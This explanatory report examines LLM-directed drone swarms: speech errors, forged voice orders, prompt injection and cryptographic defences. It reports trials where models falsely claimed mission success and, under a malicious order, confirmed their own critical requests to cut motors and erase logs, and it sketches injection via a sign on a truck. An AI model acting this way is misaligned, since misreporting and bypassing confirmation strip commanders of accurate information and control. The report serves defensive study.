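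Word error rates can also make a system look worse than it is. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested software on 250 radio calls from pilots. Despite fairly large word error rates, the software identified the speaker's aircraft and intention with high accuracy, especially when it had information about the setting. *AIRHILT* (2025) points out that the measure does not capture how an error affects the people relying on the transcript. Dropping "not" from an order could reverse its meaning, but it counts as one error, the same as dropping "please". None of these recordings comes from a military radio, so the error rate for real orders in combat could be higher or lower than any reported here.

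### Misheard, misread, invented or falsely reported

Readback can catch a misheard word, but it will not help if the software gets the words right but misinterprets them. For example, a commander might say "the north side of the bridge" to mean the river bank, while the model interprets it as the northern face of the bridge itself. Reading the phrase back would not reveal the difference. Showing the commander the planned point on a map would be a better check. Sautenkov and colleagues' system does this before the drones leave, but they did not test whether operators notice mistakes on the map.

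Models also invent things, some of which are harmless because software can recognise them. In the main ArduPilot trials, the models made 14,769 requests to DroneServer. Four were for functions that do not exist, and the software refused them. An invented coordinate is more dangerous because it looks like any other coordinate. Sautenkov and colleagues discard answers that place several buildings at equal distances along a straight line, because they reason that the model must have invented them. This check would miss a single plausible invention.

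False reports of completion may be the most troubling failure for a commander, who often has no other source of information. In 62 of the 123 failed DroneServer trials, the model reported success to the operator. In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the model treated the server's acceptance of a flight command as confirmation that the drone had arrived, and sent the next command too early. All 20 ended with a claim of success. In one trial, a model reported that the mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point, where it should have been.

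In 30 of the 62 cases, the false statement came from the researchers' own server and the model only repeated it. In the 18 trials where an error was plainly visible to the model, it made no false claims. Clear error messages, and a separate program that compares the drone's position with its goal, would therefore probably prevent many false reports, but not all. On one real aircraft, a barometer that had overheated and then cooled in the air from the propellers falsely registered a climb. The autopilot descended to compensate, so every altitude display stayed steady. A model that accurately reported the displayed altitude would still have given the wrong height.

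### A hundred orders in a row

Suppose a system carries out each order correctly 98 per cent of the time, about the best rate in *MultiUAV-Plat* for basic operations. If each order succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 orders is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

or about 87 per cent. A failure becomes more likely than not by the 35th order. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through all 100 without one, the system would need to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time on each order.

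Real errors are not independent, because they have shared causes. In the DroneServer trials, a model that failed once to upload a route on PX4 tended to fail every time, and a single fault in the server accounted for 16 failed trials. Noise from gunfire near the commander would similarly cause speech recognition errors in several orders in a row, probably when those orders mattered most.

When errors cluster like this, the average is still two failures per 100 orders, but many runs of 100 orders would contain none and a few would contain a lot. The 87 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the chance that a given run includes a failure, and it doesn't measure how many failures a bad run could contain.

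Some obvious precautions are also less effective when errors share a cause. A model given the same order twice may well make the same mistake both times, and a second copy of the model cannot reliably check the first one's work. Adding drones does not help either if they all depend on one reading of the order, because a model that picks the wrong bridge will send every drone there.

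## Could a cloned voice pass for a commander?

A cloned voice could probably pass for a commander if the listener relies on the sound of the voice. The US Army's published procedures for checking a radio order use encryption keys and secret code tables, and a cloned voice defeats neither. The danger is that soldiers may skip those checks because they recognise the commander's voice, or that software may have no such checks. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an AI-cloned voice being used to give a forged order inside a military command channel.

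### False orders in 1943

Forged voice orders are much older than AI. In 1943 German night fighters, guided by radio from the ground, were shooting down more and more Allied bombers. Britain responded with Operation Corona, in which German speakers imitated the ground controllers and told the pilots to land immediately, head for another patrol area or fly a false course. *Operation Corona*, a page from SMU's physics department, says that the British recruited and trained German Jews who had escaped to Britain, because they spoke the language perfectly.

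In Corona, which began on the night of 22 October 1943, the British impersonated German controllers by radio. They used it on every raid from 3 November. Besides speaking perfect German, the impersonators had to broadcast on the German controller's frequency, with a signal strong enough to seem to come from the pilots' own controllers. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, listeners at RAF Kingsdown noted the frequency whenever a German controller came on the air, and the transmitting station at Rugby then had less than two minutes to tune to it.

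Nobody measured how well Operation Corona worked. According to the Rugby account, it was a success, but the number of aircrew it saved will never be known. The German reaction is better evidence. Secret WW2's *Operation Corona* reports that the Luftwaffe replaced its male controllers with women, and the British responded by putting German-speaking women on the air.

The Luftwaffe tried to use a quality of the voice as a password, but this failed because the British could hear the change and find speakers to match. The Corona speakers also had an easier job than an impostor on a company radio net would have today. They imitated a role, so a pilot only had to believe he was hearing some German controller. An infantry company has one commander, whom the people on the net have heard speak many times, and until recently that familiarity gave some protection.

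### An old threat in the manuals

Military writers use the term "imitative deception" for sending an enemy false transmissions that imitate genuine ones. An older U.S. Army manual, *Meaconing, Intrusion, Jamming, and Interference Reporting*, covers it under "intrusion" and lists voice instructions, false targets, coordinates for artillery and replayed recordings of data transmissions as things an enemy might send.

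The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) warns that the enemy has experts whose only job is to enter radio networks by imitating friendly stations. An almost identical sentence appears in *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, a chapter of an older Army manual, so the Army was planning for skilled impostors well before anyone could clone a voice on a laptop.

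Such an impostor is most likely to succeed when call signs are confused, signals are weak, and combat is imminent or under way, according to an undated U.S. Army training course. An enemy operator may add to the confusion by sending garbled messages or starting arguments on the radio net. According to the course, weak signals also make identity checks less reliable.

The 2020 manual discusses the sound of a person's voice as a security risk. An enemy who recognises a radio operator's voice or favourite phrases can work out which unit is talking, even after the unit has changed its frequencies and call signs. The manual therefore tells operators to stick to standard procedure words and minimise accents and pet phrases. Following this advice also makes operators harder for their own side to recognise.

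### How soldiers check a spoken order

Suppose a voice on the radio tells a drone operator to leave the bridge and search a village instead. The operator may have several ways to check the order, and each verifies something different.

The first obstacle is the radio's encryption. Only a radio with the right key can decode the speech, so an outsider without the key cannot follow or join the conversation. The Army's 2020 manual requires separate authentication only on radios without such secure devices, so on an encrypted net users rely largely on the key to identify the speaker. But the key identifies only the radio. If the enemy captures a radio with its keys loaded, an impostor can use it to send orders encrypted just like real ones. The manual has an appendix on recovering from compromised keys, so the Army clearly expects this to happen to some of them.

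Call signs are weaker evidence of who is speaking. They change from time to time, so an old list is useless, but anyone listening to an unencrypted radio net can pick up the current ones.

Challenge and reply is stronger. Both stations hold the same secret table, and when one reads out a challenge, the other must look up the reply. In an example from the U.S. Army's *Operating Through Radio Jamming and Deception*, the challenge is "Charlie X-ray" and the correct reply is "India". The station that receives the call always makes the first challenge, according to another page of U.S. Army course material. Otherwise, an impostor could challenge first, which would sound official and might yield a valid reply to use later. A station waits no more than 15 seconds for an answer and issues a new challenge if the reply comes late, according to a further U.S. Army training text. The limit presumably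 leaves an impostor little time to get the answer elsewhere.

Even a one-letter reply is a useful test. If all 26 letters are equally likely, an impostor without the table has about a 4 per cent chance of guessing correctly. An eavesdropper who has recorded earlier exchanges can do better, but only if a challenge is repeated while the same table is in use. There are 676 possible two-letter challenges, so an eavesdropper who has heard 20 different ones has about a 3 per cent chance of having already heard the next.

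Soldiers challenge only some messages. The 2020 manual requires authentication when a user suspects that the enemy is on the net, makes a first transmission or returns after a long gap. Orders that affect the tactical situation, such as moving, shifting fire or changing frequency, also require it. An order to send the drone to a village instead of the bridge would seem to belong in that group. Cancelling an earlier order requires authentication only if the other station cannot recognise the sender, an exception that a cloned voice might exploit. A station keeping radio silence cannot issue a challenge, so the sender must include authentication in the message itself.

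The procedures are stricter for close air support, the US military's term for air attacks near friendly troops. A controller on the ground describes the target in a fixed sequence of lines, so the pilot knows which piece of information comes next. The 2003 edition of *JP 3-09.3*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for these attacks, required the pilot to read back the target's elevation, its location and any restrictions, by voice or digitally. A later edition counts the direction of attack as a restriction, so the pilot must repeat that as well.

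In one of the later edition's examples, a controller asks helicopters to attack a single vehicle, tells them to fly in over his right shoulder and orders them to keep their fire west of a named road. The pilot repeats the restrictions. The controller gives permission to fire only after the pilot reports seeing both the controller's position and the target. Crews of armed drones use the same formats. Some details may have changed since that edition, because *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) dates the edition then in force to 2019.

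Like any readback, this exchange can catch wrong words but not impostors, and the manual covers identity checks separately. Special operations gunship crews, for instance, authenticate the controller or the ground party before the attack, preferably en route. When a gunship has to fire very close to friendly troops, the request includes the ground commander's initials. These show who has accepted the risk, but they are not secret, so they are weak evidence of who is speaking.

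| Check | What passing it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted radio | The radio holds the right key | The enemy has captured the radio or the key |
| Call sign | The speaker knows the current call signs | The speaker learned them by listening |
| Challenge and reply | The speaker can use the current table | The table is stolen, or the speaker is a prisoner |
| Fixed format | The speaker knows how to make such a request | The speaker learned the format from a public manual |
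| Readback | Both stations have the same words | Both are repeating a forged order |
| Familiar voice | The sound resembles the commander's | It is a clone, a mimic or a recording |

None of the methods in the first five rows depends on how the speaker sounds, so a cloned voice does not help an impostor who lacks the key and the table. It does help with the sixth row, which the manuals do not list as a form of authentication but which people use all the time. A tired operator who hears a familiar captain in a hurry may well put off the challenge.

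### What cloning changed

A voice-cloning program typically starts from a model that has learned, from recordings of many speakers, how people generally pronounce words and how voices differ in pitch, tone and rhythm. Given a short sample of a new voice, the program calculates a set of numbers that describe it. It can then produce any sentence in that voice, including ones the person has never spoken. Some programs start from text, while others change the voice in a recording or live stream of someone else's speech and keep the words and timing, which suits a live conversation better.

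The model has already learned how speech works in general, so it needs only a little audio to learn what is particular to one speaker. The US Army's Ghost Machine is one example. Special operations soldiers demonstrated it to reporters on a gaming laptop in April 2024. An instructor in psychological operations, who gave only his first name, Achilles, said in Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* that 30 seconds to a minute of audio was enough for an outstanding clone on powerful hardware, but that weaker computers needed more.

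One contractor built the program in about six weeks. The interface used a free, open-source tool, and the models behind it were commercially available. The main costs were the contractor and Achilles' own training. A state with a much larger budget could easily do the same, and so could many non-state groups.

More audio gave better results. The instructors had gigabytes of recordings of a man who hosts a fake podcast for one of their exercises, and Achilles called the clone of the man's voice "perfect", down to the breathing and the pauses. But he was describing his own program at a display, and a fair test would be much harder. Soldiers who know the officer would hear real and cloned orders over a military radio, without being told how many were fake. The testers would also need to count how often the soldiers rejected real orders, because a unit that doubts every order is not safe either.

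Thirty seconds of a company commander's speech is easy to get. Nextgov mentions intercepted communications and public data as possible sources. An officer who has given one interview, or spoken for a minute on an unencrypted radio, may already have supplied enough to clone their voice.

Armies have used other people's voices before, but they needed the speakers' cooperation. In the 2010s, American special operations soldiers broadcast messages from the relatives of fighters serving the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony to persuade the fighters to desert. Ghost Machine doesn't require the speaker's consent, and its operator doesn't have to speak the language. In one demonstration, a fictional Chinese commander told his troops to surrender, in words translated automatically from English. Achilles could not say whether the Chinese was good. Even if the voice were perfect, a language model might give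 the forgery away by phrasing an order as a civilian would.

The soldiers had more trouble getting the sound to the enemy. They were teaching students to hang loudspeakers from drones, and one had built a speaker from car parts for $40. A voice from a loudspeaker can frighten or mislead people, but it doesn't reach them over the radio net where they expect orders, with the right call sign and key. Ghost Machine made the voice easy to produce, but access remained much the same problem as in 1943, when the British needed a powerful transmitter and an open frequency.

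Ghost Machine is more than two years old and no longer shows how good voice cloning can be. Its figures are more useful as an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since cloning a voice in late 2026 should take no more audio, money or time than it took one contractor in early 2024.

### What the known fakes did

Most public cases come from the war in Ukraine, and most are propaganda aimed at a large audience. On 16 March 2022, pro-Russian hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian media website. In it he appeared to say he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and to call on the armed forces to surrender. Hackers also put the message on a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker, according to *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine*, a survey by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

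The deepfake of Zelensky announcing a surrender was crude, with a head that sat badly on a motionless body. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, report that the government had already warned soldiers not to believe such an announcement and that Zelensky quickly posted a denial. They conclude that the deepfake fooled nobody. Pro-Kremlin channels boasted that some Ukrainian troops had surrendered because of it, but these channels had a clear motive to say so, and DFRLab gives no evidence that it happened.

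Hetzner and Kahn also guessed that only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake video. Video is harder to fake than sound alone, but even for video the estimate later looked too low. By November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources had produced three videos of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in which he seemed to blame Zelensky for the death of an aide. The gestures and facial expressions were still awkward, though DFRLab considered them an advance on the Zelensky fake. Visual flaws like these could not expose a forged radio order, which carries only sound.

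RBC-Ukraine's *Russians spreading deepfakes with Ukraine's top officials* describes one fake video in which General Zaluzhnyi appeared to call for a coup and tell the military to disobey the authorities' "criminal orders". This came close to being an order, but it circulated in public and did not come down the chain of command. The Ukrainian armed forces advised people to check whether a video had appeared on an official source, which is sensible because the check relies on the channel rather than the face or voice.

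The fake video of Colonel Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, relied mainly on a cloned voice. Its makers replaced the sound in a genuine video from May 2025 so that he seemed to accuse the government of leaving dead soldiers unidentified to avoid paying their families. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1133* dates its circulation to late June 2025. Olenin's *Russia spreads fake news about Ukrainian commander Andrii Biletskyi* cites unnatural facial expressions and a finding by the detection service Hive Moderation that 99 per cent of the audio was artificial. The people spreading the video also misidentified the unit Biletskyi commanded.

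The most useful evidence in that case was the original recording, in which Biletskyi said nothing of the kind. Fact-checkers had time to compare it with the fake. A drone operator who hears an unexpected order has no original to compare it with and perhaps a minute to decide.

The closest case to a forged order is a video call in which hackers used doctored footage of Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's former president, to impersonate him to members of the International Legion, foreign volunteers fighting for Ukraine. The hackers drew them into agreeing with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. The Kyiv Independent investigated and concluded that Russian disinformation actors were responsible. According to DFRLab, the impostor could blame flaws in the picture on a supposedly poor connection.

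This call shows that an impersonation can fool soldiers in conversation when it targets a few people and there is an excuse for anything odd. Bad connections are routine on military radio and need no excuse. But the hackers asked only for opinions, and Poroshenko was no longer in office and had no authority to give orders, so the call does not show that the soldiers would have moved a unit on his word.

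Forged orders also differ from propaganda in what they need to succeed. A surrender video has to persuade many people who can compare notes, and the person it imitates can deny it within the hour. A forged order has to get past only one operator or one program, and a denial is useless once the drone has acted. But a forged order is usually harder to deliver, because it has to get onto a particular net and fit the mission in progress, while anyone can post a video. There is therefore little reason to infer from the failure of the Zelensky fake that forged orders would fail too, or from the spread of propaganda fakes that forged orders are common.

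The lack of a public case is roughly what one would expect whether such attacks were absent, rare or merely unsuccessful. Units in combat areas ordinarily classify all their reports of intrusion and jamming, according to the older U.S. Army reporting manual. It rates a suspected intrusion from an unknown source as confidential, and a report that identifies the hostile source and its location as secret. The victim of a successful forgery might also blame the result on a misunderstanding.

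### Could software hear the difference?

Speaker verification software might help. It compares a voice with stored recordings of the person it is supposed to be and scores how alike they are. Somebody has to choose the score that counts as a match. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real commander more often, perhaps because the commander is shouting, is out of breath or has a cold. At any threshold, the software still measures resemblance, which cloning programs try to produce.

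A fake-speech detector is trained on examples of real and artificial speech to detect the traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. It may therefore miss the traces of a cloning program whose output was not among those examples. An enemy can choose a new program, or test several against any publicly available detector.

Radio makes both jobs harder. A typical voice channel adds noise and removes the higher frequencies, where some traces of synthesis may lie. Some digital radios also reduce speech to a compact set of numbers, from which the receiving radio rebuilds the sound. A genuine order then reaches the listener as partly synthetic speech, and a detector trained on clean recordings could flag it as fake. The speech recogniser in *ASTRA* made far more errors on real radio traffic than on clean recordings. Spotting a fake relies on finer details of the sound than recognising a word does.

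Even a good detector has a problem with numbers. Suppose that a force gives 10,000 spoken orders, of which 10 are forgeries, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of forgeries but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine orders. These figures are invented for illustration. The detector catches 9 of the 10 forgeries. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,990 genuine orders, or about 500. The chance that a flagged order is really a forgery is

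$$P(\text{forged} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 10}{0.90 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9}{508.5} \approx 0.018$$

Of about 509 alarms, 9 are correct, or fewer than one in fifty. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 genuine orders.

The result depends heavily on how common forgeries are. If the enemy sent all 10 forgeries during one attack, among 100 orders in total, the same detector would raise about 13 or 14 alarms, 9 of them for forgeries, which would make each alarm far more useful. But during an attack, soldiers shout over gunfire and signals fade. If the noise caused the detector to wrongly flag 20 per cent of genuine orders, it would raise 27 alarms even if it still caught 9 forgeries, and it would probably catch fewer.

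Whether 500 false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the order, the detector stops about 500 genuine orders to catch 9 forged ones, and some of the 500 could be orders to cease fire. If it only prompts a challenge from the code table, the delay is small. At 15 seconds each, the longest a station should wait for a reply, 509 challenges would take a little over two hours, spread over 10,000 orders, compared with nearly 42 hours for challenging every order.

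The detector passes one forgery as genuine, so that forgery would get through if soldiers stopped challenging the orders that the detector clears. Soldiers can safely add a challenge when the detector raises an alarm, but they should still make every challenge that the rules require when there is no alarm.

Even without the detector, the code table would work well against the 10 impostors. Each would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing a challenge by guessing one letter, while the detector misses one impostor in ten. A genuine officer with the right table passes however hoarse he sounds. The best argument for having both is that the table fails completely if the enemy has a copy, and a detector might then be the only remaining way to tell that something is wrong.

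### What a familiar voice proves

A voice that sounded like the commander's used to be fairly good evidence that the commander was speaking, because very few people could imitate a particular officer well. That reasoning no longer holds, because a laptop and a minute of audio may now be enough to clone the officer's voice.

If the captain sounds wrong, uses unfamiliar phrases or does not know where the platoon is, the operator has a good reason to issue a challenge. But a familiar voice does not justify skipping a check, because an impostor will work hardest on the things that listeners notice. Operators will find this hard, because people recognise voices without trying and may feel foolish challenging somebody they have known for years.

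Even a genuine voice does not prove that an order is authorized. The commander may be a prisoner, or the enemy may be replaying a recording of an earlier transmission. Challenge and reply helps against replay, because an old recording is unlikely to contain the right answer to a new challenge, but it cannot show that the person answering is free.

An impostor might not need a cloned voice to give orders through an automated command chain. A human operator might notice that the captain sounded like someone else, but speech recognition passes on only the words, so the language model receives the same text whether the speaker was the captain, a mimic or a synthetic voice. Unless the designers add an identity check before the speech is transcribed, or require a digital signature on the order, any clear voice that reaches the microphone could give the drones their instructions.

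## Where could a forged command enter the system, and what would stop it?

A false command could enter at the microphone, in the transcript, in the language model's input, on the control link or at the aircraft itself. Cryptography stops most forged or altered radio messages if it is switched on and the enemy does not have the key. It does not stop a false command that the model itself issues because of a misleading sentence in its input. The main defence against such commands is ordinary software that limits what the model can make the drones do. Public tests of this software are small, and most come from its developers.

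### Before the order reaches the model

At the microphone, a false command could come from an impostor with a cloned voice, a recording, or an officer in the same vehicle who is talking to somebody else. The simplest counter is to accept speech only from a headset or radio that holds a secret key, and only while its user is logged in and pressing a button. This would not stop an enemy who has captured the device, or someone who is forcing an officer to use it.

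The transcript is text, so anyone who can get into the computer that holds it can change an order without imitating anybody. The tags described below can protect the text once it exists, but they cannot correct a word the speech recogniser got wrong.

Readback is more useful if the software displays the order on the terminal issued to the company commander instead of repeating it to whoever spoke. If the voice was forged, the real commander then sees an order they never gave. This takes a few seconds and works only if the commander is looking at the screen.

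Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer takes typed orders, so its safety tests start after both of these points.

### Orders and observations in the same stream

A language model works from its context, which in a drone system would contain the commander's order, the designers' standing instructions, descriptions of the functions the model can call, and the drones' reports so far. The model receives all of this as one stream. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats some text, sound or image in that stream as an instruction.

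Suppose the commander sends a drone to look at the north side of the bridge, and one of the trucks there carries a sign telling all unmanned aircraft to leave the area. A human analyst would report the sign and carry on. A language model might well do the same, but nothing in its design guarantees that it won't obey the sign. An intercepted text message, a web page or a place name returned by a map service could carry a forged command in the same way.

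An enemy can use the board to influence the model's commands without impersonating the commander, which forging a radio message would require. The commander and the camera are genuine, the picture is unaltered, and the command that the model issues after reading the board carries a valid signature. Stronger passwords or better keys would not change the outcome, because authentication establishes who sent each message, and here every message came from the right sender.

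*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers that connect language models to outside tools, traces several kinds of vulnerability to their design. The servers, like DroneServer, use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Before a model fills in the details of its next request, it reads the descriptions of its tools and the material it retrieves through them, and it treats both as trusted context. A false tool description could therefore mislead the model as effectively as a false report from a camera.

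Ramos Silva and Burke treat text from outside services as inert data, and describe this as "mitigation, not proof". A firmer defence is to let the image software return only entries from a fixed list, such as "truck, 3, stationary", so that the words on the board never enter the model's context. The commander would also lose words that might matter, so the software could show them to a person without passing them to the model that commands the drones.

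Even with a fixed list, an enemy can still park three dummy trucks by the bridge. Requiring different sensors to agree makes that sort of deception harder. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulation in which air and ground drones respond to an intruder. The software proposed a response only after both radar and a radio-frequency sensor had detected the intruder, which took an average of 12.2 seconds from the first detection by an acoustic sensor. Nearly all of that delay came from the distances in the scenario rather than from computing. A dummy truck might still fool two sensors if it were designed to deceive both.

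### Limiting what the model can do

If injected text can get through, designers have to plan for harmful requests from the model. DroneServer treats the model as an untrusted commander and puts every request through the same sequence of checks. The server identifies the program making the request, classifies how dangerous the function is, and checks whether the program has permission to use it and whether it is making such requests too often. It then checks for any required confirmation and tests the request against the height and speed limits, the geofence and the condition of the aircraft. If the checking program has an internal error, it blocks the command.

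The danger of a command depends on the situation. Disarming the motors is routine on the ground, but DroneServer classes it as critical in the air, along with clearing the geofence. When a model requests a critical function, the server returns a one-time code and a plain statement of the consequence. The server carries out the request only if the model resends it with the code before the code expires.

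The server stopped much of what the models attempted in the trials with the malicious order. It rejected every forged code and a climb to 5,000 metres, and it slowed down models that kept requesting critical functions. In a single turn, one model requested to cut the motors, arm the aircraft by force, take off to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs, and the server rejected all four requests.

The confirmation step did not stop models that persisted, because they could read the code in the reply they received. They confirmed their own requests and cut the motors, and some also erased the logs. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge this limit and propose a second step outside the model's reach, which they have not built. For the bridge mission, that could mean sending the code to the commander's terminal. A busy commander might still approve the request without reading it, which *Identity Management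 for Agentic AI* (2025) calls "consent fatigue".

The researchers also wrote 29 attacks on their own server, including forged, expired and reused codes. The server responded as specified in all 29 cases, including four commands that it was supposed to allow. Six of the 29 only check that faults found earlier are still fixed. The result shows only that the checks work on the attacks their designers thought of.

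Checks can also go wrong when two programs interpret the same number differently. Height can be given as a distance above sea level, above the launch point, or measured downwards. Ramos Silva and Burke report that, five times in their code, confusion among these turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. No enemy was involved, and a valid signature would not have revealed the error.

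### What permission checks catch

Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, measured how much a permission check adds. The protocol is for microcontrollers, the small, cheap computers in household devices and sensors. Each device has a manifest, a file that lists its functions, the permission each one requires, and the allowed range and unit of every number. A program called the Bridge compares the language model's request with the manifest and refuses any request that does not match before any data reaches the device.

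The test device was a smart lamp with three functions, which set its brightness, set a text label and rebooted it. Yang gave 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, to five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. The models produced 675 usable function calls, and Yang ran the same calls through several checking systems. "Capability escalation" here means a call to reboot the lamp in a session that doesn't have permission to reboot it.

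| Type of call | Number of calls | Refused by MCP's basic format check | Refused with Yang's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability escalation | 138 | 0 (0%) | 138 (100%) |
| Prompt injection | 160 | 2 (1%) | 125 (78%) |

The 100 per cent is close to true by definition, since the Bridge refuses any call the session has no permission for, and this session had no permission to reboot. This also makes the check valuable, because nobody has to judge why the model made the call. But the check protects only the functions that a mission does not need. A drone on a reconnaissance flight can be denied permission to release a weapon, but a drone on a strike mission needs that permission, so the check would not stop an injected sentence that changed the target.

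The prompt-injection result is weaker than it looks. The model obeyed the injected text and tried to reboot the lamp in only 7 of the 160 calls, and the permission check caught all 7. In the other 153, the model had copied the text into the lamp's label. Limits on the length and content of labels caught 118 of these and let 35 through. The first version of the protocol had no such limits and stopped 30 per cent of the injection calls in a smaller run. Yang added the limits after seeing that result, so the defence was partly fitted to the attacks in the test.

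A strange label on a lamp is harmless, but text fields would matter more in a swarm whose programs pass tasks to each other in ordinary sentences, as Scout AI's Fury does. One model could copy text from a field into its message, and the next model could follow that text as an instruction.

The benefit came from the checks rather than from anything special about Yang's protocol, since a well-written description in OpenAPI, a common format for web services, did equally well. MCP's poor score applies only to its basic format check, and a server that uses MCP can add its own checks, as DroneServer does. Yang did not test closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and left out every prompt that produced no function call, so 7 in 160 is not the rate at which attacks succeed. Results from a lamp also do not show how the system would perform on an aircraft.

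Such checks can be fast enough to be practical. *SINT Protocol* (2026), a preprint from the developer SINT Labs, describes a gateway between language models and robots, drones or industrial machines. The gateway requires a signed permission for every request, sorts requests into four levels of approval and enforces limits on speed, force and location. It added no more than 5.1 milliseconds to 99 per cent of requests. That figure comes from 600 repetitions on one Apple M3 Pro computer with all the data in memory, and it excludes delays from the radio, the model and any human approval. SINT Labs has not yet validated the system on a real robot. Still, a language model takes seconds to decide what to do, so even a gateway ten times slower would add little to the wait.

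A permission can also depend on who gave the order. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs outside the model's software. Each function call must include the identifier of the latest message from a user whose identity the gateway has verified, and the gateway ignores any information about the user's identity that the model's software supplies. Under this rule, a board on a truck cannot start a mission, because it is not a message from a verified user. It might still divert a mission that the captain had started, because the altered command would include the identifier of the captain's genuine order.

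A log can't stop a forged command by itself, but after a drone has gone to the wrong place, it may be the only way to tell whether the cause was a cloned voice, a misheard word or an injected sentence. To make this possible, the log has to include the recording, the transcript, everything in the model's context and each command sent. It also has to resist tampering. Each entry in SINT's log includes a hash that depends on the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. DroneServer's log only accepts additions but is unsigned, which Ramos Silva and Burke list as a limitation.

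### How a tag protects a message

On the control link, a false command is a forged, altered or repeated radio message. The standard protection is a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can calculate. MAVLink's signatures are one example of the general formula:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}(k, \text{counter}, \text{message})$$

Here *k* is a secret key held by the ground station and the drone, and the counter goes up with every message. Suppose message 41 tells the drone to fly to a point north of the bridge. The ground station calculates the tag from the key, the number 41 and the text of the command, then sends the number, the command and the tag. The drone recalculates the tag and obeys if the two tags match and 41 is higher than the last number it accepted.

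An enemy who changes "north" to "south" in transit needs a new tag, and cannot calculate one without the key. If the enemy records message 41 and resends it an hour later, the tag is valid but the receiver rejects the old number. Changing the number to 42 also fails, because the tag was calculated using the original number.

A counter alone cannot detect a delayed message. If the enemy blocks message 41 and delivers it ten minutes later, before any higher-numbered message has arrived, the drone will accept it. Many systems therefore use the time as the counter and also reject messages that are too old. Authentication does not defend against jamming, because jamming stops messages from arriving at all.

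Protection should run all the way from the device that issues the command to the aircraft. An encrypted network between them is not enough. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests in which a compromised 5G base station altered a drone command while the ground station's session looked normal.

### The limits of MAVLink signing

With a timestamp as the counter, the formula in MAVLink's guide to signing is

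$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{SHA256}_{48}(\text{key} + \text{header} + \text{payload} + \text{CRC} + \text{link ID} + \text{timestamp})$$

where the plus signs join the pieces end to end, the CRC is a checksum for accidental errors, and the subscript means that only the first 48 bits of the result are kept. With the timestamp and the link number, signing adds 13 bytes to a message.

Guessing a signature is impractical because there are 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 281 trillion, possible values. An enemy sending a thousand guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average to get one forged message accepted. The realistic weaknesses are in how people set up the system.

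The most important weakness of message signing is that drones may not use it at all. The older MAVLink 1 has no authentication, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), and in MAVLink 2 it is optional. Even with the signing setting turned on, the PX4 autopilot accepts every message until somebody installs a key. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that an attacker with access to PX4's MAVLink interface could run arbitrary commands on it without cryptographic authentication. The advisory lists the defense industrial base among the sectors concerned. The entry in NIST's vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), classifies the fault as missing authentication for a critical function and links to PX4's instructions for signing.

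An open network port alone can give an attacker that access. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their own PX4 simulator had been accepting commands from the open internet. They also found that a host could look locked down while some of its ports were still open, and they discovered the open ports only by probing the system from outside. They now run everything on a private network with no public ports.

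Signing also has exceptions. PX4 always accepts unsigned radio status reports, reports of nearby air traffic and collision warnings, in case they come from equipment that cannot sign. None of these is an order, but a drone could still change its flight path if its software reacts to a false collision warning. MAVLink's guide also allows designers to accept messages with a wrong signature, for instance to find a lost drone whose key has become corrupted. It recommends that the ground station mark such information as untrusted.

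Protection against replay depends on a clock. According to PX4, most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, which can leave it with a saved time from when somebody last installed a key. An old recorded command might then appear new until the drone gets the correct time. MAVLink's guide advises systems to save the time at least once a minute and to correct it when they receive a GPS signal.

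The key is stored in a file on a removable memory card. Anyone who can take out the card can read the key, or turn signing off by keeping the card. The PX4 project argues that this is no worse than letting someone holding the aircraft change the key by cable. That is reasonable for a civilian drone in a locked shed, but armies lose drones over enemy territory, where the enemy may recover them.

### The right key in the wrong hands

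Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also produce one, because both use the same key. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes MAVLink 2 as requiring all devices on a network to share one key. An enemy who recovered that key from a crashed drone could send the other drones orders that pass the check. However, MAVLink's guide allows separate keys for separate connections, which would limit the damage to one aircraft or link. Digital signatures limit it further, because the drone holds only a public key, which can check orders but not create them.

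A captured ground station is worse than a captured drone because it is built to issue orders. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, point out that encrypted military radios cannot stop such a station from sending unauthorised commands. Their design, from the Portuguese Military Academy and the research institute INESC INOV, uses one document to establish a device's identity and another to establish its authority. The first is a certificate that identifies the device sending a message. The second, signed by the tactical commander, names the devices at either end of a link, lists the commands the first may send to the second, and expires at a set time. The drone checks every message against that list, so a captured station with permission only to watch cannot take control.

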